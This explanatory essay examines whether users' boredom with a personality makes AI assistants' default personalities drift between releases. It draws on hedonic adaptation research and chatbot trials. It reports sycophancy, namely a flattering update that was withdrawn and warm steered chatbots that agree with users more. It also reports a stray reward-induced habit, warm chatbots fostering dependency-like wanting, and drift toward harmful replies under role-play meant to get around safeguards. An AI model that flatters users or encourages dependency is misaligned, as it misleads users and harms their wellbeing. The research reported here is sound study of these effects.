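# How Users' Taste for Novelty Could Make AI Assistants' Personalities Drift

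## What is an assistant's default personality, and what would it mean for it to drift?

In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model after users complained that it could be preachy. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the new version cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath.", which were part of a tone that could feel "cringe".

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it, which developers have trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. An assistant's default personality is how it responds when the user has not chosen a style, including how warm and how long its replies are, how often it jokes or adds a caveat, and whether it uses emoji. Developers change this personality from release to release, which is called version drift. Of the many possible causes, one proposal is that users enjoy a new personality,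 get used to it and want another, so developers who follow their users' wishes end up changing the personality in a cycle.

### How a developer makes a default personality

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Because that writing comes from many kinds of authors and speakers, the resulting "base model" can continue a text in almost any voice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the later stages, together called post-training, as teaching the model to play one character, the helpful assistant.

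OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

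Much of the information about what people like comes from preference data, which records which of two responses people chose. A developer can use these records to train a reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If a warm reply scores one point above a cool one, the reward model predicts that people will pick the warm reply about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward warmth, even if nobody at the company decided it should be warmer.

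Rewards can also produce habits that nobody wanted. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT‑5.1, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed for an optional "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, that reward scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers outside that style, probably helped by the reuse of model-written answers as training examples. Users noticed this version drift, but a taste for novelty played no part in it.

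A quicker tool is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation and that users don't normally see, because changing it requires no training. In January 2026, OpenAI used one to make GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational, as listed in its *Model Release Notes* under "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". So a default personality can change between two releases while the underlying model stays the same.

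Before a launch, developers often run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices between responses, and patterns of use. These results strongly influence launch decisions. In April 2025, the company launched an update that test users seemed to like, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update within days because the new version flattered people.

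Finally, some developers publish a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that states the model's intended character, meaning its values and manner. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually written for zero to three months ahead, and not a claim that current models behave that way. Training may lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, or generalise badly to situations it never covered.

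The document also makes some traits firmer than others. Tone is a default that the model may adjust based on hints in the conversation, but the model should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also dropped most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. That probably leaves more of the assistant's manner to training signals and system prompts, which are how users' tastes influence it.

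### Drift between versions and drift within a conversation

Researchers also use the word "drift" for a change in personality within a single conversation, while the model itself stays fixed. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and collected up to 1,200 answers per role. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these for each role and for answers the model gave as the ordinary assistant. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the assistant average, which gave a direction they named the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

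Part of the axis exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. The researchers took two base models, which had only been pretrained, and pushed their activations toward the assistant end. The models then completed the phrase "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned during pretraining.

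To observe drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistants stayed close to their default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. This suggests that the models were responding mostly to what the user had just written, and much less to where they had already drifted.

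The drift matters for safety because replies far from the assistant end of the axis were more often followed by harmful ones. When the researchers kept the model's position on the axis above a minimum, harmful responses to prompts that use role-play to get around safeguards fell by nearly 60%, and scores on ability tests did not drop.

An assistant's personality can drift during coding too. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took a real coding session of 1,242 turns, copied it at 12 points, and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model with no earlier conversation tends to reply that it has no preferences, while one deep in a session may name Python. On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after filler text of the same length. The shift had often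 appeared by the earliest point measured, and inserting one short exchange reversed it in nearly all the models where this was tested.

Starting a new conversation undoes drift that happened within the previous one, because the assistant returns to its default. Version drift is a change in that default, so it affects everyone who uses the new release. The hypothesis about novelty concerns only version drift. Drift within conversations still matters for measurement, because comparing a new chat with one release to a long chat with another would mix the two effects. A fair comparison gives both releases the same opening messages in new conversations.

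### Trend, random walk and cycle

Suppose that someone rates the warmth of eight successive releases from 0 to 10. These invented scores show three ways in which the default could move:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Random walk | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Cycle | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

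In a trend, the scores keep moving in one direction. In a random walk, each step starts where the last one ended and goes up or down by chance, so past steps don't help predict the next one. In a cycle, the scores reverse and return, so past steps do help. If a cycle turns after every two steps, for example, the next step after two steps up is down.

The random walk and the cycle in the table both change direction three times, which is also the average for seven steps decided by coin flips. So getting warmer, then cooler, then warmer again isn't enough to show that an assistant's personality is following a cycle. A regular pattern is only slightly better evidence when there are just eight releases. Coin flips would produce a perfect "two up, two down" rhythm about 3% of the time, and some perfect rhythm of one, two or three steps each way about 9% of the time.

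Warmth is also only one of many traits. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the variation among their roles. Anyone who checks enough traits for a cycle will find one, so it's important to choose the trait before looking at the record.

### The hypothesis in five links

The proposal that a taste for novelty drives version drift holds only if five claims are all true. Even if each claim independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in six.

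1. **Users tire of a personality.** The model stays the same and people enjoy it less. Evidence against this would be a group of users whose ratings of one unchanged model hold steady or rise over weeks. It would also count against the claim if newcomers disliked a manner as much as long-standing users do, since newcomers have had no time to get bored. "Stop. Take a breath." could be a case of either kind: irritating on first reading, or fine once and unbearable by the fortieth time.

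2. **They then want a different one.** People who are bored might instead use the assistant less, or stop noticing its tone. The claim would be in trouble if users who had a free choice mostly kept the personality they knew. There are some signs of this. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company, responded with grief when an update changed the companion's personality. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that some people grow accustomed to a model's style and find its loss frustrating. And Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes of tone can trigger a backlash. These reactions may come from a vocal minority, but they are the opposite of what this link predicts.

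3. **That wish reaches the developer.** It could travel through ratings, preference data, complaints or falling use. It could also get lost. A bored user may never press thumbs-down, and if some people tire of warmth while others tire of brevity, their wishes cancel out. What would count against this link is ratings and usage figures that look the same whether or not users are bored. Plain dislike clearly does get through: OpenAI made GPT‑5 warmer after users called it too cold, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports. But finding a model cold is different from being tired of it.

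4. **The developer changes the default.** A developer might hear the wish and leave the default alone, for example by offering a menu of styles so that bored users can switch for themselves. It might also hold to its intended character; OpenAI wrote of preserving a "familiar and stable experience" in the same announcement that changed the tone. The link would fail if changes of personality turned out to have other causes, such as safety fixes, new training methods or a stray reward like the one behind the goblins.

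5. **The changes reverse and return instead of settling.** A steady trend would count against this, and so would swings that shrink. A developer that overshoots and then corrects itself might produce warmth scores of 3, 8, 5, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, which reverse several times and then stop. The timing of complaints helps to separate the two explanations. If users are tiring of each personality, a release should be popular at first and lose its appeal over the following weeks or months. If the developer is simply missing its target, the complaints should start in the first few days.

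## Why does enjoyment fade with repetition, and when does it grow instead?

Users tiring of an unchanged personality would be a case of hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure or displeasure from something that stays the same. Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, gave this idea its best-known name, the hedonic treadmill. They suggested that emotions adjust to circumstances much as the nose adjusts to a smell. On this view, someone whose life improves soon treats the improvement as normal and needs another one to feel the same pleasure. Their chapter didn't test this with new data on happiness.

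### A reference level that moves

Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, trace the mathematics to the psychologist Harry Helson. In 1947 Helson proposed that people judge an experience against an "adaptation level", the level that feels neutral, and that this level is the average of what they have experienced before. A plain average has an odd consequence: a fancy dinner last year counts as much as one last week. Later models therefore give recent experience more weight. In each period, the reference level A moves a fixed fraction a of the way toward the stimulus x:

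new A = A + a(x − A)

Pleasure in any period is x − A, so whatever beats the reference level feels good and whatever falls short of it feels bad.

Suppose a new assistant is warmer than anything a user has met before, with a warmth of 10 on an arbitrary scale. The user's reference level for warmth starts at 0, and a is 0.3.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (x) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
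| Reference level (A) | 0 | 3 | 5.1 | 6.57 |
| Pleasure (x − A) | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.43 |

The assistant hasn't changed, but the user's pleasure falls by 30% each period.

Now suppose the developer replaces the assistant at the start of period 4. If the new one has a warmth of 8, it gives a pleasure of 8 − 6.57 = 1.43, which is less than the old one would have given. Because of this treadmill, keeping pleasure at 10 would take a warmth of 10, then 13, then 16, then 19. If the replacement instead scores 8 on a quality the user has not got used to, such as dry humour, the reference level for that quality is still 0 and the pleasure is 8. Under adaptation, a new quality therefore adds much more pleasure than more of the old one. Version drift would be a trend if developers made every release warmer than the last, but a cycle requires them to drop a quality and later return to it.

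The figure of 8 assumes that the user doesn't miss the warmth. If humour replaces warmth completely and the user still expects a warmth of 6.57, the loss is 6.57 and the net pleasure is 1.43 again. If the developer adds humour and keeps the warmth, the total is 8 + 3.43 = 11.43. The right sum depends on what people keep comparing. Frederick and Loewenstein think that a Christmas bonus probably doesn't spoil January's ordinary salary, because people treat the two as separate. But they also cite a proposal that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations. If so, users might miss the warmth for longer than they had enjoyed it. The rule that predicts boredom with a personality can therefore also predict that users will want it back. The reference level for warmth also falls while the warmth is absent, so warmth can feel fresh if it returns.

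The rule also leaves out pleasures that need no comparison. An average pizza still tastes good, as Frederick and Loewenstein point out, and they suggest adding a constant c, so that pleasure becomes c + (x − A). With c = 5, the four values in the table become 15, 12, 9.9 and 8.43, and they level off at 5 instead of 0. An assistant that reliably fixes someone's code probably has a large constant whatever its tone. Its user could adapt completely to the personality and still enjoy using it. (Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply a similar rule to users' satisfaction with AI's growing abilities, though as an argument without new data.)

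A reaction can weaken because a person's reference level shifts or because the person becomes desensitised. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a prisoner in a seven-foot cell who is at first so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once seven feet feels neutral, the prisoner is less miserable but cares more about the extra two feet. Another prisoner might become desensitised and stop caring about the size of the cell. Both prisoners would report less distress over time.

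The same ambiguity applies to users whose enthusiasm for an assistant fades. If their reference level has moved, they should quickly notice a small change of tone and might welcome it. If they have become desensitised, they won't mind which personality they get, and the developer has little to gain by changing it. Asking users how much they enjoy the assistant can't show which has happened. A better test would be to change the tone slightly and see whether long-standing users react more than newcomers do.

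### What speeds or slows the decline

Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, sort the causes of fading enjoyment into physiological feedback, changes in perception, and self-reflection. Physiological feedback, such as a full stomach, has little to do with reading text. With changes in perception, people respond less to something that stays the same, partly because their attention goes elsewhere. Self-reflection reduces enjoyment when people think about how often they have had the same thing.

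The evidence that self-reflection affects enjoyment is strong. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) describes an experiment in which people looked at a beach photo for five minutes and then marked on a scale how much they had seen of it. The researchers had set the range of the scale so that some people's answers looked high and others' looked low. Those whose answers looked high enjoyed the photo less the next time, although everyone had looked at it for the same length of time. In another experiment, people listened to the chorus of their favourite song 20 times. Three weeks later, their liking for it had hardly recovered unless the researchers first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard since.

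If boredom depends partly on noticing repetition, users should tire of some features of an assistant sooner than others. A stock phrase is easier to count than a generally patient manner. Online jokes about the phrase might work like the beach-photo scale, by making people aware of how often they have seen it. Redden also reports that people tire most of the aspect that stands out, and that shoppers switch between flavours of crisps more than between brands. By analogy, users might get sick of goblins but stay happy with the rest of ChatGPT's personality, in which case a developer could fix the problem by removing that one habit.

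Enjoyment fades more slowly when people notice differences. In one study in Redden's *Reducing Satiation* (2008), participants ate 22 fruit-flavoured jelly beans and rated their enjoyment as they went. Their enjoyment fell more slowly when the labels named the flavour, such as cherry or orange, than when every label just said "jelly bean". Two further studies found the same effect. But *When Promoting Similarity Slows Satiation* (2018) found, in five studies using music, art and food, that looking for similarities could also slow the decline. Its explanation is that people grouped everything into one experience and then saw how varied that experience was. In both accounts, people tire more slowly when they are aware of variety. An assistant's answers vary widely in content, so users who pay attention to the content may be slow to tire of the assistant's manner.

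Breaks slow adaptation too, though people don't expect them to. In a 2008 study, Nelson and Meyvis gave people a three-minute massage, either continuously or with a 20-second pause in the middle. According to PsyBlog, people predicted that the continuous massage would be more enjoyable, but those who had the pause enjoyed theirs more. Breaks also slow adaptation to unpleasant things. The Guardian (2024) reported that 82 of 119 people said they would want a break from an irritating noise, but people who got one suffered more overall because it interrupted the process of getting used to the sound.

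*Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* (Nelson, Meyvis and Galak, 2009) tested the idea in a more everyday setting. 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, about half of them with the original advertisements and the rest without. They then rated it against another sitcom on a scale from −5 (definitely prefer the other sitcom) to +5 (definitely prefer *Taxi*). The average rating was +0.92 among students who saw the advertisements and −0.90 among those who did not. Another 74 students, who only read a description, predicted the reverse.

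To test whether the episode had only looked good next to bad advertisements, the researchers showed another 102 students a four-minute cartoon, and interrupted it for half of them with an advertisement that people liked about as much as the cartoon. The interrupted version still scored higher, at 5.38 out of 7 against 4.47. In later studies, the benefit disappeared for viewers who adapt slowly and for videos that people don't tire of, which is good evidence that the breaks worked by disrupting adaptation.

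People use assistants in sessions separated by hours or days, so experiments that repeat a stimulus back to back probably exaggerate how fast users would tire of a personality. Breaks don't always prevent boredom, though. Redden cites a study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks and didn't tire of it, but the favourite song was still stale after three weeks.

Variety and appreciation seem to matter over longer periods. *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) connects adaptation with variety, surprise and a person's aspiration level, the standard they come to expect. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2012) developed the same approach, and *Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) cites their work for the finding that people who regularly practise gratitude often stay happier with their current circumstances for longer. The meaning of an activity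 can also matter. O'Brien and a colleague gave people $25 to spend, $5 at a time, on the same small treat each day. Those who bought the treat for someone else adapted more slowly than those who bought it for themselves.

Another of O'Brien's experiments comes closest to a change of personality, because it changed how people consumed something without changing the thing itself. Some participants ate popcorn with their hands and others with chopsticks, which none of them had ever used for popcorn. The chopstick group enjoyed the popcorn more in the first round but not in the second. This is a novelty effect, a temporary rise in enjoyment that occurs only because something is new. If a new tone of voice has the same effect, users will prefer it at first even when it is no better than the old one, and the developer will soon need another. But a few minutes of eating popcorn can't show how long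 the effect would last for an assistant.

Asking users whether they expect to get bored is an unreliable way to find out whether they will, because people can err in both directions. O'Brien's team stopped visitors as they left a museum exhibit and asked some of them to predict how much they would enjoy going round again, while others actually went round again. The second visit was less dull than predicted, probably because people noticed things they had missed. Assistants also give users plenty to notice on a second look, so a survey of expectations could overstate boredom. But Redden notes that people underestimate how much they will tire of a product once they own it.

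People also differ widely from the average. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* groups people by whether their enjoyment stays flat, falls steadily, or drops early. A modest average decline in ratings of an assistant could therefore come from a minority who tire of it quickly, while many others don't tire of it at all. In that case, changing the default for everyone would be a crude response.

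### When repetition makes people like something more

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that repeated contact alone can make people like something, which is now known as the mere exposure effect. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence that people rate common words more favourably, are more attracted to people they have met more often, and prefer familiar music. Such experiments usually use things that people feel neutral about at first. Frederick and Loewenstein mention photographs of men's faces and, for American listeners, Pakistani folk music.

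Enjoyment of food can also grow with repetition outside the laboratory. In one study that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, workers at a remote Alaskan fish cannery could have doughnuts, which weren't normally part of their diet, on 13 occasions over 29 days. They ate more of them as the month went on. Many adults also enjoy coffee, beer and chilli peppers every day, though they once found them unpleasant.

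Two experiments by Kahneman and Snell help to explain when liking rises and when it falls. People who ate their chosen flavour of ice cream on eight consecutive days came to like it less. People who ate plain yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less too, but they came to like it more. The yogurt was unfamiliar and not very appealing at first, so their liking had more room to grow than it would for ice cream that was already a favourite.

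The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970 that repetition has two effects on liking. It makes an unfamiliar thing easier to take in and less unsettling, which raises liking, but it also produces tedium, which lowers it. Most of the first effect comes early, while tedium builds up, so liking rises and then falls in an upside-down U. Liking for complex things should peak later, because there is more in them to get to know.

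In 2017, Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from published experiments and found that, on average, liking followed an inverted U, as Simply Psychology notes. Such a curve can be written as L + bn − dn², where L is the initial liking and n is the number of exposures. Liking peaks at n = b/2d and returns to its initial level at n = b/d. With the invented values b = 0.4 and d = 0.01, it peaks at the 20th exposure and returns to its initial level at the 40th. The real values for an assistant are unknown. The analysis found the inverted U for visual stimuli but not for sounds, and most of the experiments used stimuli much simpler than a conversation partner.

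Still, if enjoyment follows an inverted U, a new default personality that seems odd at first may grow on users before it bores them, whereas the adaptation rule puts the greatest pleasure in the first period. Complaints in the first week could then fade even if the developer does nothing, but a developer that reverses the change straight away won't find out. Generalising from a trial of a few days is also risky, because the same users could be warming to the assistant in the first week and tiring of it by the tenth week.

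### How complete is adaptation?

In its simplest form, the treadmill theory implies that people return fully to neutral. The study most often cited for this is Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman's 1978 comparison of lottery winners and accident victims. Frederick and Loewenstein give its main figures. The researchers interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1,000,000 within the previous year. The winners' happiness ratings averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for a control group and 2.96 for people whom accidents had left paralysed within the previous year.

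These numbers can't show that the winners adapted, because nobody measured their happiness before the win or just after it. It may have risen and fallen back, or the money may never have made much difference. The study also had too few winners to rule out a lasting gain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average for 22 people would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, twice the difference between winners and controls. The accident victims scored 0.84 points below the control group, though many readers found their score remarkably high. The study does show that large changes of fortune can go with smaller differences in happiness than most people would guess.

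Later research has moved away from the idea that people return fully to their usual level of happiness. Veenhoven's *Is Happiness Relative?* re-examined and rejected several famous claims, including the one about lottery winners. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon kept the idea of adaptation but argued that people's usual level of happiness isn't neutral and that it differs from person to person, partly because of temperament. Luhmann and Intelisano's *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (2018) reviews how studies that tracked the same people for years overturned the assumption of complete adaptation. In one study that Frederick and Loewenstein cite, for example, widows and widowers took almost a decade to approach the life satisfaction of people who had not lost a spouse.

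A small pleasure like an assistant's tone might fade more completely than grief does, but some pleasures people take in their appearance don't seem to fade at all. In a study of 900 cosmetic and plastic surgery patients, satisfaction rose from 70% at three months to 85% after four years, though patients may feel some pressure to say the operation was worthwhile.

Ratings can change even when enjoyment doesn't. Someone who has been lifting light weights will call a medium one "heavy", but may only be using the word differently. Similarly, a user who has tried a better assistant might give the old one three stars instead of five but enjoy it as much as before. Measuring behaviour as well can help. Researchers asked injured veterans to hold a finger in hot water. Those with more severe past injuries took longer to call it painful (10.1 seconds against 4.7) and kept the finger in for longer (58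 seconds against 27). This suggests they felt less pain, although they may just have thought they should endure more. Researchers studying an assistant could check whether people whose ratings fall also use it less or switch to another style.

Irritations can also grow with repetition, which Frederick and Loewenstein call sensitisation, with noise as their main example. Researchers interviewed people living near a new highway 4 months and 16 months after it opened. The residents' annoyance had not faded, and the share who thought they would never adjust had risen from 30% to 52%. The noise may be hard to get used to because it varies so much, with random bursts from loud motorcycles. An assistant's verbal habits also appear unpredictably. If users react to them as residents do to traffic, complaints will build up over months about habits that nobody ever enjoyed. Late complaints are therefore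 weaker evidence of a taste for novelty than they seem.

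## Do users tire of a chatbot's personality?

In spring 2025, about 2,000 people in the UK each spent four weeks talking to one version of a chatbot, whose personality stayed the same throughout. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that warm versions became less engaging over the month and cool versions more engaging, though the warm ones were still more engaging at the end. This is the most direct test so far of whether users tire of a personality, because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions.

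### Five levels of warmth in one model

The researchers needed chatbots that differed in warmth and in little else. They began with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, and had several AI models write thousands of pairs of replies. In one reply of each pair, the assistant tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotion or talking about experiences it claimed to have had. In the other, it stayed formal and detached. The researchers then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers v that changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations in one of its layers:

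new activations = old activations + λv

Adding v makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added or subtracted. The five versions in the trial had a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unaltered.

Describing each personality in a system prompt would have been simpler, but users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with prompted personalities moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for the steered model. In a separate study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose with λ, while the replies stayed about as coherent as before.

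The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. In tests over a slightly wider range, from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. People who tired of the warm versions may therefore have tired partly of constant agreement.

Each of the 2,028 participants kept one version throughout and talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. About half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the rest debated UK policy. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for about half of all participants. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on three scales: boring to engaging, dislike to like, and unhelpful to helpful.

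### The warm versions lost most of their lead

In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cool ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Between those sessions, ratings of the warm versions fell by 3.2 points (0.17 per session) and ratings of the cool versions rose by 3.6 (0.19 per session), so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cool versions more engaging.

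The adaptation rule predicts this pattern, since a pleasantly warm manner and a disappointingly cool one should both come to feel normal. Mere exposure could also have made users like the cool versions more.

The mood ratings suggest that people's enjoyment changed, not just their use of the scale. Participants reported their mood before and after conversations, and the warm versions improved it by 2.5 points more than the cool ones on average. The improvement from the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session, while the improvement from the cool versions showed no reliable decline. A new standard for judging chatbots wouldn't obviously change how people rate their own mood.

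The two slopes are less certain than the difference between them, because anything that affected all the participants equally would shift both. If practice in talking to the chatbot added 0.1 points per session for everyone, for example, the appeal of warmth would be falling by 0.27 points per session instead of 0.17, and the appeal of the cool manner would be rising by only 0.09. Random assignment gives good evidence that the gap between the warm and cool versions narrowed by 0.36 points per session, but it can't separate boredom with warmth from such shared effects. General boredom with the study can't explain the narrowing, however, because the cool versions became more engaging.

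Participants rated the warm and cool versions about equally helpful (the average difference was 0.22 points), and no reliable difference developed over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the pleasant manner while their judgement of the chatbot's usefulness held steady. That is plausible, but the two groups gave similar helpfulness ratings from the start, so the warm versions had no advantage to lose. A stronger test would use a trait that makes a chatbot more helpful at first, such as asking good questions, and see whether that advantage lasts.

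Appeal peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot may have seemed to be pretending to be human. A developer that makes its assistant too warm could therefore get complaints before anyone has had time to tire of it.

The most appealing level of warmth may also change as people get used to it. Suppose the appeal of warmth level λ starts as 10λ − 10λ², which peaks at λ = 0.5. If a month of use lowers appeal by 4λ, it becomes 6λ − 10λ², which peaks at λ = 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the peak of any similar curve would also shift toward less warmth. A developer following its long-standing users would then make the assistant somewhat cooler and stop there, so its personality would level off rather than cycle.

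### Converging is not the same as reversing

After a month, people still rated the warm versions 4 points more engaging than the cool ones. If that gap kept closing by 0.36 points per session, it would disappear at about session 32, and people would then start to find the cool versions more engaging. If it instead shrank by about 5% of its current size each session, it would still be 1.5 points at session 40 and would never reverse. The adaptation rule predicts the second pattern. The researchers fitted straight lines to the ratings, so their slopes don't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

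The trial also can't show that a new personality would have restored the lost appeal, because nobody was switched to one. To test this, researchers could take people who have used a warm version for 20 sessions and give half of them an equally warm one with a different sense of humour. If novelty matters, that group's ratings should jump and then fall back, while the other group's continue as before. Researchers could also move some people from the warm version to a cool one, since people who have got used to warmth might notice its absence most.

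Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, came closer to introducing a new personality. They had 110 existing users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, people saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Those who attributed more of a mind to their own companion, or felt more attached to it, tended to do the same with the new chatbot. This suggests that much of the response to a chatbot comes from the person using it, and that a new one can stop seeming different within weeks.

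But the participants still had their old companions, and the questionnaires didn't cover which chatbot they preferred. Only 84 of the 110 completed the fourth week. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether bored users would welcome a replacement.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Repeated use can change how much people want to talk to a chatbot, as well as how much they enjoy it. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can crave something they no longer much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this by asking participants each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

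People who had the warm versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. People's sense of being understood by the chatbot and connected to it fell by 1.7 points per week, again faster with the warm versions. So over time people found the chatbot harder to give up, although they found talking to it less satisfying.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a desire that had been building all month. This matters for version drift because users also lose access when a developer retires a model, and they may not know how much they will miss the model until the developer announces a date.

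The researchers supplemented the questionnaire with a behavioral measure. At the end of the study, participants could leave straight away or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). People in a separate group, who had talked to the chatbot only once, had about half the odds of saying goodbye. However, the researchers didn't assign people at random to one conversation or a month of them, and overall, people were not reliably more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cool ones. Some people may also have said goodbye just to be polite.

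Interest in future AI companionship is clearer evidence that warmth increases wanting. After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek such companionship than people who had used the cool ones, though they had gained no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

The researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They combined the engagement and likeability scores to measure liking, and used the weekly sadness score to measure wanting.

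| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less have received the most attention because this pattern resembles the early stages of dependency. Warmth made the pattern somewhat more common, with one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cool one. Among people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who debated policy with a cool version. The categories are crude, since someone whose liking slipped by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who became thoroughly bored.

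The table also shows that liking rose for 59% of participants, with all versions combined. The novelty hypothesis is about users who enjoy a personality less and are ready to move on, and the 18.1% whose liking and wanting both fell fit that description best. People in the 23% group may be bored too, but they would probably keep using the assistant and might object if it changed. A developer watching usage figures could easily mistake them for satisfied customers.

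### Why other studies found steady or rising ratings

Several other studies found that people's opinion of a chatbot stayed steady or improved with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a summary of each person's survey answers, and a third group's had no information about the person. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and more useful. These ratings rose about as fast without personalisation, so repeated contact seems to have been enough. Ratings of how appropriate its replies were didn't change.

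Five sessions may be too few for boredom to show. At the rate in the UK trial, a warm chatbot would lose only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale between the first session and the fifth. The rise also fits the early part of the inverted U from research on mere exposure. All the participants were still learning what the chatbot could do, so their growing skill could have hidden a small loss of interest in its manner.

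The effect of learning is clearest in practical work. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) tested whether enthusiasm for AI tools that guide users through a task is just a novelty effect. Twelve people used a seven-step tool to write openings for social media posts about science, and their enthusiasm outlasted the novelty over ten sessions in three weeks. After taking about four sessions to get to know the tool, they rated it 12.1% more useful than before, mainly because they had learned to edit the prompts to suit themselves. With 12 participants the exact figure means little, but it makes sense that people get more out of a tool once they know how to use it. The study doesn't show that they enjoyed the tool's tone any more.

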